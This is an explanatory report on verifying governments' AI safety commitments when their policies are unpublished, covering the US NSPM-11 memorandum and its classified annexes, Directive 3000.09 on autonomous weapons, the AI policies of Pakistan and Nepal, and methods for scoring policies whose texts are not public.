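# Unpublished government AI policies and how other states can verify AI safety commitments

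## What it means to credit, compare or verify a commitment when the policy is unpublished

Governments make public promises about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in laws, executive orders, treaties and summit declarations, but the policies for carrying them out are often partly or wholly unpublished. Some of these policies concern weapons or intelligence, some are unfinished, and some are internal rules not meant for outsiders. Other governments, and the researchers and journalists who track what states do about AI, still have to decide how much to trust these promises. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem for decades with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

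In this field, a commitment is a state's public undertaking, legally binding or not, to do something or refrain from it. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump made one by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in the US military and intelligence agencies. It requires that the AI they adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. Applied to a weapon, that definition does not specify whether a person must approve each strike or only watch, or how many seconds that person must have to intervene. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and set the same deadline for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders cannot tell whether the annex tightens the public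 promise, makes exceptions to it, or deals with something else.

The revised text was not available when analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai and US Senator Gallego (2026) responded to the order to update the directive. The Fudan analysts read the order as leaving the United States room to adjust its arrangements for human oversight. Gallego wrote to the defense secretary within a week, asking what would protect soldiers and allies if the revision rushed weapons into service, shortened their testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

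### From promise to conduct

When a government's AI policy is unpublished, any of four things can be hidden or false. The public promise is what the government tells the world it will do. The adopted policy is the text the competent authority approved. Implementation consists of the orders, training, budgets, tests and software settings that put the text into practice. Conduct is what soldiers, officials and machines then do.

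A promise can be so loose that hardly anything would break it. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, it described a requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is appropriate. A policy can also contain exceptions that no one mentioned in public. Implementation can stall for lack of money. NSPM-11 calls for a test range for military and intelligence AI, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the promise of rigorous testing could remain in place even if the range is never built.

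Conduct can drift even when the rules are sound. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported from a Washington hearing where critics doubted that people could check targets at machine speed. An officer who approves targets faster than anyone could examine them meets a requirement for human approval on paper, but does not exercise the human control that was promised.

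A foreign analyst with complete, authentic copies of the annex and the revised directive could judge whether the public promise described the policy fairly. She would still not know whether units had received the orders, whether testers had run the tests, or what operators did in practice. Her copy of the directive could also become outdated, because the memorandum requires a review every year.

An outsider can sometimes check a state's conduct without reading its policy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of the naval agreements of the early 20th century. States could count another navy's battleships, so they did not need to see its internal orders. The agreements had no cooperative inspection system because states thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup.

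### Five kinds of unpublished policy

Unpublished policies differ in who can read them and in whether anyone else ever will.

- Some policies are approved and awaiting release. The authority has adopted the text and publication should be a matter of time, though the wait can become permanent. NSPM-11 sends new methods for testing AI to White House officials for review before publication, and then adds "where appropriate", so some of those methods may never appear.
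- Some public texts have a classified annex. Outsiders can read the main document and know that a secret part exists, perhaps with its subject and deadline. They usually cannot tell which part prevails if the two conflict.
- Some rules are internal and never meant for release. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a one-page memo to senior leaders and commanders with target dates for a new drone command. The public knows of it because her publication obtained a copy. Outsiders often have no idea that such rules exist, so they cannot even list what they are missing.
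- Some texts circulate in confidence among partners or within an international body. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the world's nuclear inspectorate, and its director general sent this paper to its Board of Governors under the markings "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". A government on the board and a researcher outside it could reach different judgments, each reasonable on the evidence to hand.
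- Some understandings between governments are known only from readouts, meaning each government's own published summary of a meeting. There may be no agreed text behind them, and the two summaries may differ on what the leaders settled.

Waiting helps outsiders only if a policy is due to be released. To learn what any other unpublished policy says, they depend on a leak, a decision to declassify it, or admission to the meetings where it is discussed.

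### What crediting, comparing and verifying each require

To credit a state is to count it as having taken a step, for example in a tracker, a ranking or a negotiation. This requires only proof that the step happened, who took it and when. A signed order, a vote, a budget line or sworn testimony may be enough. The usual mistake is to credit the wrong step. NSPM-11 is good evidence that Trump ordered a classified annex in June 2026, but not that officials finished one. Listing the annex in a tracker of US rules on military AI, without other evidence, would mean crediting a document only because it had a deadline.

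Comparing two states' commitments or policies means judging whether they are equivalent, or which is stricter. This requires the working text on both sides, including the definitions, the scope, the exceptions and the names of those who may waive the rules. A shared vocabulary is not enough, because two states may both promise "human control" when one means that a person approves every attack and the other means that a person can switch the system off. The second, looser meaning would fit the definition of controllability in NSPM-11. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

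A secret annex makes policies harder to compare than an ordinary gap in the record does. Since an annex can add restrictions or lift them, the public text gives neither the minimum nor the maximum of the policy. States might compare reviews of the policies instead of their texts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a suggestion to copy the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, whose members adopt common standards and submit to peer review. Reviewers from other states could, in principle, read the secret annexes and publish a finding. It is unclear whether any government would let them read its rules on military AI.

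Verifying a commitment means gathering evidence, partly independent of the state's own word, that the state is doing what it promised. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It describes the alternative as relying on goodwill. The IAEA's *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* similarly describes the agency's safeguards, its checks on civil nuclear material, as technical measures for independently verifying a state's legal commitment.

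Harack and colleagues give verification three purposes: to detect breaches so that others can respond, to deter states that expect to be caught, and to let a state that keeps its word demonstrate this officially and continuously. Some of the evidence is unilateral, such as satellite images and intelligence, which other states can gather without permission from the state under scrutiny. The rest is cooperative, meaning that the state under scrutiny actively helps prove its own compliance.

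Many promises contain nothing that can be verified. Harack and colleagues exclude declarations of intent from their study because these can build norms but leave no trace that an outsider could observe. A pledge to develop AI responsibly is such a declaration, whereas an outsider could check a pledge to keep certain chips in a certain building. Human control over weapons produces observable events, but mostly inside command posts and software that no military wants to show a rival. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort.

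AI commitments are hard to verify partly because no physical measurement can detect harmful behavior in an AI system before it occurs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, and trained experts could validate the readings independently. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that even an unambiguous condition may lack evidence trusted by all signatories.

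Comparison depends mostly on texts and verification mostly on conduct, so crediting, comparing and verifying are not successive steps. An observer can verify a limit on battleships by counting them, without knowing the policy behind the limit. A scholar can compare two published directives in detail without knowing whether either army obeys them.

Verification also differs from transparency and monitoring, although people often use the words interchangeably. A government that publishes a list of its large data centers is being transparent, and a satellite company that photographs those sites every month is monitoring them. Verification means comparing the photographs with the list and an agreed limit to judge whether the government has complied. Harack and colleagues define verification broadly enough to include reporting and monitoring, though they emphasize more robust methods. They treat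 confidence-building measures separately. These are voluntary or politically agreed exchanges of information that reduce suspicion. They are useful where no agreed regime exists, but they are not designed to be verifiable.

### Correctness and completeness

Verification often starts from a data declaration, a state's formal account of its holdings, sites or activities. The verifier has to check both whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. If a traveler declares two bottles of wine in her suitcase, a customs officer can check that this is correct by opening the suitcase. But she may also have a third bottle in her coat or a whole case in a friend's car. To check that the declaration is complete, the officer has to look everywhere else, and finding nothing means little unless the search was thorough.

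Training slides from the IAEA divide the agency's work in the same way. Checking correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material. The IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to check both under comprehensive safeguards agreements. A U.S. Department of Energy (2021) timeline records that the agency uncovered a covert Iraqi weapons program in 1991 and that its board reaffirmed both tasks in 1995.

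Completeness is harder to verify because it means that nothing has been left out. No single inspection can prove that, though finding one hidden site would disprove it. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, the agency cannot effectively address completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. This is a problem because a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

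AI inspectors would face the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect declarations to bring most existing AI chips under any future agreement, so inspectors would have to find the rest. They cite a search by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a government with spies and legal powers would do better. Company-level records cover more chips, tying 15.7 million to an owner, though not to an address. Many undeclared chips could still stay hidden.

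Assurances about policies, like those about objects, can be correct without being complete. Suppose a defense ministry assures an ally that its secret directive requires human approval before every strike, and shows the ally that sentence. The assurance is correct, but the next page may let the minister suspend the requirement in an emergency, or a separate directive may exempt air defense. Outsiders usually get extracts and summaries, which at best establish correctness. To establish completeness, they need to see the whole document and have some reason to believe that no other document overrides it.

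### Reasons for secrecy

Some reasons for withholding a policy are good. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less safe. If a state published how long an operator has to veto an attack, an enemy would know how fast to move. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep parts of their AI tests secret, so that developers and other governments cannot learn to get around them. Publishing a policy may expose intelligence sources, for instance if it names foreign systems that only an informant could have described. Negotiators who publish the limit they would accept lose their chance of getting a better one. An unfinished text can mislead readers about rules that officials are still changing.

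The bad reasons for secrecy are to hide weakness, a breach, or the lack of any policy. Weakness is the least clear-cut of these. A state may reasonably hide a gap in its defenses from an enemy, but if it lacks the staff to run the tests it promised its allies, hiding that from them is deception. An official can answer "that is classified" whether the reason for secrecy is good or bad, so other states can't tell which it is from that answer alone.

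Secrecy can also do harm when nobody intends to deceive. The law scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of state secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box", as Patel (2025) explains in a review of her book. An excerpt in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* stresses that concern about classified activity does not presume bad intent, because secrecy alone can breed sloppiness and groupthink. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks observes that fewer people help to develop a secret policy, which can make it worse from the start. At an event reported by Carnegie Mellon University, she said that unlawful classified activity is already difficult to identify, and becomes harder to identify when officials struggle to tell whether an AI tool complies with the law. A government may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that it is keeping its promise.

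The credibility of an unpublished policy depends heavily on who else has read it. A foreign government can give some weight to the word of a court, an auditor or a legislative committee with security clearance that has seen the text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. Assurances from within that chain add little to the original promise, because commanders would be vouching for their own orders.

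## National AI policies approved by cabinets before the public could read them

A government can keep outsiders from reading an AI policy without classifying it, by approving and announcing the policy before releasing the text. The cabinets of Pakistan and Nepal both did this in the summer of 2025, less than two weeks apart, and in both countries people praised and criticized the policy before the final text was available. These were civilian policies about training, funding and regulation. Both texts have since been published, so anyone can now check some of what people said about them.

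### Pakistan and Nepal

Pakistan's government had released a draft policy in 2023. The last steps took about three weeks in 2025:

- On July 24, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, co-hosted a discussion in Islamabad of what it still called the draft policy, according to United Nations Pakistan's *Media Update* (2025).
- On July 30, the federal cabinet approved the policy unanimously. Dawn's *Federal cabinet approves National AI Policy 2025* (2025) listed its goals, including a million AI professionals trained by 2030, 50,000 civic projects and 1,000 local AI products within five years, and 3,000 scholarships a year. The next day Arab News' *Pakistan approves AI Policy 2025 to create jobs for youth* (2025) attributed the same figures to the state news agency.
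- On August 3, the chair of the policy committee described the contents in a newspaper column. Salman (2025), in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all*, wrote that the policy "did not emerge from behind closed doors".
- On August 13, the IT ministry shared a copy with the media, as Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025) reported. This is the earliest dated sign of the final text outside government.

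Some of the figures reported on the day of approval do not match the official text, the *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) from Pakistan's Ministry of IT & Telecom. Its closing table of targets lists 50 civic and social projects by 2026, while news reports gave 50,000 in five years, a gap that the different periods hardly explain. The table also sets a 2027 deadline for training a million people, while the reports gave 2030. The policy is inconsistent on this target, because it plans to train 200,000 people a year, which would take five years. Other reported figures were correct, including the 3,000 scholarships, but someone who had only the reports could not have known which numbers to trust.

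The announcements also left out most of what matters for safety. The policy's section on transparency and human oversight includes commitments to keep humans overseeing critical AI operations, list public bodies' AI systems in a public register, and evaluate high-impact systems, "like advanced models", throughout their life. None of these commitments appeared in the approval-day reports. Salman's column mentioned human oversight and the register, but not the evaluations. The first reports therefore made the policy look more ambitious on civic projects and weaker on safety than it was.

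The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani civil liberties group, wrote about the policy both before and after it had the text. Its first notice, *Pakistan Announces its 1st National AI Policy after Cabinet Approval* (2025), recorded the approval, gave some highlights and warned that Pakistan had no data protection law. In a later and far more specific clause-by-clause analysis, *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), the group found no risk tiers like those in the EU's AI Act, no definition of "high risk", and no legal basis for the AI Council that is supposed to oversee the policy. It also disputed Salman's account of an inclusive process, writing that the core consultation had excluded civil society. Although the group now had the text, the analysis's introduction still repeated the early figures of a 2030 deadline and "thousands" of civic and local projects.

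Nepal's public had more information, because the communications ministry released a draft in February 2025. The ministry allowed seven days for comments, according to New Business Age's *Government unveils draft AI policy emphasizing responsible technology use*. Radio Nepal's *Nepal unveils vision for inclusive, ethical AI at Human Development Report launch* reported that the minister later called the policy final and ready for the cabinet. The cabinet approved it on August 11, and the minister announced the decision on August 14. In a column published eight days before the vote, Salman had already listed Nepal among the South Asian countries with AI policies.

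Press accounts of the approved policy relied on the February draft. New Business Age's *Government Endorses National AI Policy* (2025) reported the approval, then described the policy's contents from that draft. Prasain, in *Nepal rolls out ambitious AI policy*, at least warned readers with the phrase "according to the draft". A draft is better evidence than a list of highlights because it contains definitions and exceptions, but it cannot show what officials changed in the six months before the vote. Prasain also interviewed a ministry official, who said that the policy did not yet name a contact point for reporting problems. Governments seldom volunteer such gaps, and admitting one can be more useful to an outside assessor than another promise.

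When Nepal's final text came out is less clear. *Nepal's national AI policy 2082 (2025)* (Nepal's Ministry of Communication and Information Technology, 2025), a section-by-section summary, suggests that the text was released but gives no date. (The year 2082 is from the Nepali calendar.) In a speech on February 4, 2026, the UN's development agency credited Nepal with "releasing" the policy in 2025 (UNDP, 2026). That would put the release between mid-August and December, unless the speaker meant the approval.

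### Faults that only readers could find

South Africa published its AI policy for public comment while it was still a draft. On April 2, 2026, a minister told reporters that the cabinet had approved the draft's release. The briefing covered the policy's aims and its six pillars, including responsible governance and human-centered deployment, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). Later that month, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources. On June 5, the cabinet approved the withdrawal so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

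Neither the ministry nor South Africa's cabinet caught the invented sources in the draft policy. A summary of the six pillars would not have revealed them, nor would an official assurance that the policy was based on research. If the cabinet had adopted the text and announced only its highlights, the country could have had a policy in force that relied on nonexistent sources, and foreign trackers could have counted it as a success. Because the government published the draft before adopting it, the discovery caused only some embarrassment and a delay of a few months.

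Readers of other published policies have found smaller faults. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's national strategy, points to images that look AI-generated but carry no disclosure, although the strategy itself warns about a lack of transparency in AI. It also notes that a figure presenting the vision and mission does not match the text. Pakistan's policy has similar slips. One section gives a target of at least 20 companies benefiting by 2027 from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products, while another gives the number as 50. The table of targets lists "over 2,000 patents" in one column and 1,000 in the next. These inconsistencies are small, but a foreign official who wanted to hold Pakistan to its targets would first have to ask which figures it meant.

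Counting criticisms is a poor way to compare published and unpublished policies, because published policies tend to accumulate known defects, while nobody has looked for defects in unpublished ones.

### New Zealand's middle course

New Zealand often publishes cabinet papers with sensitive passages removed. *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 paper released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, proposed a light-touch approach to AI regulation. Every page is marked "In Confidence". According to the cover sheet, the ministry published the paper on July 25, 29 days after the date of the cabinet committee's minute, and officials label each redaction with the reason for it.

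This paper may have needed no redactions. The field for stating whether it contains any still reads "YES / NO [select one]", but the numbered paragraphs run from 1 to 41 without a gap, and none has a redaction label. The paper even includes criticism from the Privacy Commissioner, who worried that the work program would take too long to produce a shared national approach and wanted the cabinet to see a full draft sooner.

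Labelling each cut helps readers judge how complete a released text is. If a government removes one paragraph on national security and marks the place, readers know where the gap is and roughly how large it is, and they can assess the rest as usual. They still have to trust the ministry to label every cut, and the labels would not reveal a separate secret paper. For an ordinary civilian policy, though, labelling is a small burden for the government and spares outsiders from treating the whole text as unknown.

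### How trackers and indices count a policy nobody has read

Most people who compare countries' AI policies use a database or a ranking instead of reading the policies. These sources handle missing texts in very different ways.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, runs the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organizations. OECD analysts and contact points in each government submit the entries. A typical one, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), has fields for status, start year and whether the initiative is binding, but none for whether the final text is public. In September 2026 the OECD page for Pakistan listed a digital authority and a provincial cloud policy but not the national AI policy that the ministry had released a year earlier. The page for Cambodia listed a "National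 Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030", which it described as a draft. The navigator is therefore weak evidence that a listed policy is final or that an unlisted one does not exist.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation in more than 50 markets, organizes its records by events. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes a "policy lifecycle approach", in which an entry moves through stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* labels a draft UNESCO guideline "under deliberation" and a published International Monetary Fund paper "adopted". Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet approved establishment of National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) also uses the label "adopted", based on a cabinet decision of June 8, 2026. This is a sound way to record that a government took a step, but because the same label covers a document that anyone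 can download and a decision known from an announcement, a user could not filter for policies that a cabinet has approved but not released.

Rankings are harder to produce because they need a number for every country. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023), published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, scored a government's "vision" on a single yes-or-no question: whether it had a national AI strategy. The researchers answered this by desk research, and a strategy counted the same whatever it contained. Where data were missing on other indicators, they usually filled in the average for countries of the same region and income group. They could not do this for some of North Korea's gaps, and they attributed its low score partly to the lack of data.

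In the later edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries on 69 indicators. They rank China 8th but warn that this probably understates its capabilities, partly because the government discloses little about its initiatives. The warning is fair, but readers who see only the ranking will miss it. They also count 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with strategies "in place or under development", which combines finished and planned policies in one total. They do separate the two for ethics principles, which 14 countries in the region are developing and only Namibia has published.

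Another option is to leave the score blank. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* gives Germany and the United States no score for 2025 because they did not take part in the survey. This avoids inventing a number but discards whatever both governments had already made public. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African AI policy, avoids the problem by narrowing its question to how governments describe their priorities. It codes only publicly available documents, from thirteen countries and the African Union, and does not claim to measure what governments do.

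### Scoring by range

A scorer can use the public evidence about an unpublished policy without guessing at the rest by giving the policy a range of scores. Suppose two imaginary countries are scored on ten equally weighted safety criteria. Country A's published policy meets four. Country B's policy is unpublished, but an official summary confirms that it meets three. Nothing is known about the other seven, so B's true score could be anything from 3 to 10. The two countries can't be ranked, because A is ahead if B's score is 3, they are tied if it is 4, and B is ahead if it is 5 or more.

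Any single number for B hides this:

| Treatment of B | B's score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| No text, no marks | 0 | A leads by 4 |
| Half marks | 5 | B leads by 1 |
| Full benefit of the doubt | 10 | B leads by 6 |
| Range | 3 to 10 | Undetermined |

In the first three rows, the winner depends on the scorer's rule for missing texts. Giving B a zero is wrong because the summary confirms three criteria. Giving it a three still puts A ahead, because that counts the seven unanswered questions as failures.

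Assigning probabilities to the unknown criteria does not settle the ranking, because the result depends on a guess about a text the scorer has not read. If B has a one-in-five chance of meeting each of the seven unknown criteria, independently of the others, the probability is 42% that B is ahead, 37% that the two are level, and 21% that A is ahead. If the chance is one in ten, the probability is 48% that A is ahead and only 15% that B is. The approval-day reports on Pakistan's policy omitted the public register and the evaluations of advanced models, though both were in the text. This is a reason to be cautious about defending the lower guess on the grounds that governments advertise their best features, so whatever a summary omits is probably missing.

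New evidence narrows the range one criterion at a time. B would certainly be ahead if two more criteria were confirmed, while A would certainly be ahead only if B failed all seven. If one criterion were a contact point for reporting problems, an admission like the one Prasain obtained in Nepal would lower the top of the range from 10 to 9. A released extract or a labeled redaction can also narrow the range.

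The minimum score in the range is only as reliable as the summary it is based on. Pakistan's approval-day figures would have met a checklist requirement of at least 1,000 civic AI projects, but the table in the final text would not have. A cautious scorer would therefore raise the minimum only for criteria supported by quoted text or by a source that has seen the whole policy, and would list the rest as the government's claims.

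### Credit for adoption, and credit for content

Withholding all credit until a text appears would be unfair to governments that are just slow to publish. Pakistan's cabinet adopted a policy on July 30, 2025, so a tracker that showed nothing until August 13 would have been wrong for two weeks. It would have been wrong about Nepal for perhaps months. A small ministry may need time to translate a policy or correct its final version, so delay alone is not evidence of bad faith.

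Trackers could fix this by scoring adoption and content separately. On July 30 a tracker could have recorded the date Pakistan adopted its AI policy and left the content unscored or given it a wide range. Two weeks later it could have replaced that with a definite score. Nepal's entry could have linked to the February draft, labeled as a draft. South Africa would rightly get no credit for adoption, but its entry could record that it published a draft and withdrew it for rework.

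Because adoption and publication are separate steps, governments have an incentive to adopt a policy without publishing it. If they get headlines and credit on yes-or-no indicators for adoption, a cabinet can get most of the benefit on the day of the vote and never release the text. Trackers could counter this by showing how long each adopted policy has gone unpublished, so that readers can distinguish a trivial two-week delay from a two-year one.

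Ranges can also hide a weak policy. A government whose policy meets two of the ten criteria would rank below country A if it published the policy, but its position can be listed as undetermined if it does not. That is accurate for a ranking, but a practical decision can use the bottom of the range instead. For example, a third country might share health data only with partners whose AI policies meet at least four of the ten criteria. It can accept A and tell B that it has shown three so far, without claiming that B's policy is worse than A's. B could then qualify by releasing only enough of the text to prove that it meets one more criterion.

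## The classified annexes to the US memoranda on AI and national security

Pakistan and Nepal eventually published the AI policies they had announced, but two US memoranda on AI in the military and intelligence agencies each have a public text and a classified annex. President Joe Biden issued the first, NSM-25, in October 2024. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which left several of its most important rules to documents that officials had not yet written.

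### Two memoranda and two annexes

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) directed agencies to make their rules on national security AI "as transparent to the public as practicable and appropriate". It also required a separate public framework that would prohibit some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones. A use was high-impact if an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks, for example to safety, human rights or international norms. For these uses, agencies had to weigh the benefits and risks, check data quality, test the system, train and oversee its users, and keep monitoring it.

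NSM-25 also gave departments 180 days to issue their own guidance and make it public as far as was "feasible and appropriate". Each department could attach its own classified annex, so the secret part of the policy might have been spread over many documents. The deadline fell in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, and it is unclear how many departments met it.

The annex to NSM-25 is described in a single sentence, according to which it covers "additional sensitive national security issues, including countering adversary use of AI" that endangers the United States. This is the only specific subject named, and the word "including" means the annex may cover others. The description is therefore not enough to conclude that the annex dealt mostly with foreign threats and hardly touched the safeguards on American systems.

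The equivalent sentence in NSPM-11 is even vaguer, stating that the annex will "address sensitive national security issues" without giving an example. The memorandum also does not name anyone responsible for writing the annex, although it assigns the other policies in the same section to particular officials. The 2024 annex already existed when the public text came out, whereas the 2026 annex was due within 90 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 mentions the update to the autonomous weapons directive but not the annex, so a foreign official who read only that summary would not know that a classified annex was coming.

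NSM-25 required seven government bodies, including the Pentagon and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, to report to the president within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. Their reports had to account for the tasks in the classified annex as well as the public ones. Outsiders would not have seen these reports, but they knew that someone was supposed to check on the classified tasks. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such requirement for its annex, though the annex may contain one.

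### The end of the 2024 framework

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but doesn't list that guidance. It probably includes the 2024 framework, which NSM-25 ordered and relied on for the detailed rules. The framework's prohibitions and its safeguards for high-impact uses therefore most likely lapsed as government-wide policy on June 5, 2026. Individual agencies may have kept similar rules for longer, because NSPM-11 directs them to update their own policies only after the new guidance arrives.

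To protect the framework from this, NSM-25 set minimum contents for it and for "any successor document", including guidance on prohibited uses. Those requirements ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum.

The replacement is a governance policy, also due within 90 days, from the White House budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. NSPM-11 calls for the policy to be consistent with the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate" and to include implementation and reporting requirements. It does not call for them to prohibit any particular use or to publish the policy. Until they issued it, there was apparently no public, government-wide list of forbidden uses of the kind NSM-25 had required.

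NSPM-11 itself prohibits national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because it covers only what is already unauthorized or unlawful. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), points out in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the memorandum does not settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

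The status of the 2024 annex is less clear. It presumably lapsed with its memorandum, which would have left a gap until the new annex was ready. But officials could have kept some of its orders in force through another secret document, and the public text would be the same either way.

### Promises and deadlines in NSPM-11

The central safety promise in NSPM-11 is that all AI adopted for national security will be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives, and controllable if they can monitor it and take corrective action.

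None of these definitions includes a number. Someone has to decide how often a system can misidentify targets and still count as reliable, and that figure would probably appear in the test methods, which officials will publish only "where appropriate". The definitions also concern whether a system does what the government wants, without limiting what that may be. A drone that attacked exactly the people its commander chose could meet all four standards even if the choice was unlawful. The same clause separately requires systems to comply with law and policy, so the strength of the promise depends partly on policies that outsiders have not seen.

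The clause also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on. Nguyen connects this to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's contract terms can give outsiders evidence of a limit that does not come from the government alone. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which will probably make such terms rarer.

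The memorandum sets deadlines for at least five documents that would help an outsider judge these promises. It calls the defense secretary the Secretary of War, a secondary title the administration introduced in 2025.

| Document | Who must produce it | Due in 2026 | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | September 3 | None stated |
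| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and budget director | September 3 | None stated |
| Annex | No one named | September 3 | Classified |
| AI risk strategy and baseline security practices | Secretary of War and the heads of national intelligence and the NSA | October 3 | Review "prior to publication" |
| Test methods | Secretary of War, through the head of the NSA, and the head of national intelligence | October 3 | Review "prior to publication, where appropriate" |

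During the week of the September deadline, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the revised directive as forthcoming. By early December there was no public sign of the directive or the annex, and it was unclear whether the governance policy had appeared.

The Pentagon did release other guidance on AI in this period. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes procedures that the department's chief information officer signed on August 31. Nothing shows that they were among the documents NSPM-11 required. The leaked memo that Vincent obtained on the new drone command sets deadlines of January 7, 2027, for choosing a commander and October 1, 2027, for initial operations. Her account of the memo does not mention a revised directive, but this is weak evidence because a one-page memo about organization would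 not need to mention one. The Pentagon is building the command while outsiders cannot tell which rules its weapons will have to meet.

Officials would be unlikely to announce a classified annex, so the lack of news is almost no evidence about whether they finished it. The lack of news about the directive is more informative, because the U.S. Department of Defense publicly announced its January 2023 revision. The announcement included a statement from the deputy secretary, who called the directive evidence of a commitment to responsible and lawful weapons. Silence in 2026 therefore suggests a delay or a change of practice. Judging which is more likely depends on how earlier delays ended, such as the delay to the US rules on drone strikes.

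### Directive 3000.09 and the "human in the loop"

Until a revision appears, the January 2023 text is the latest public version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written by Congress's own research staff, explains that the directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does:

- With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or a specific group of targets. People often call this having a human "in the loop".
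- With an operator-supervised weapon, the machine can select and attack targets while a person watches and can stop it. The human is "on the loop".
- With a fully autonomous weapon, the machine selects and attacks targets after activation without further human intervention. The human is "out of the loop".

The directive permits all three. Every weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that judgment can come before the machine picks a target. A commander might decide that a drone should search an area for an hour and attack any air defense radar it finds. She has then judged the place, the time, the weapon and the type of target without approving any individual strike. In a 2018 paper, the US government defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

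The directive also requires testers to check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If its software changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

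Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defense official cited the directive to claim that the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when using autonomous systems. The directive contains no such general rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's database entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* describes the policy more accurately, as requiring that humans be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, which is much less than requiring them to approve each attack.

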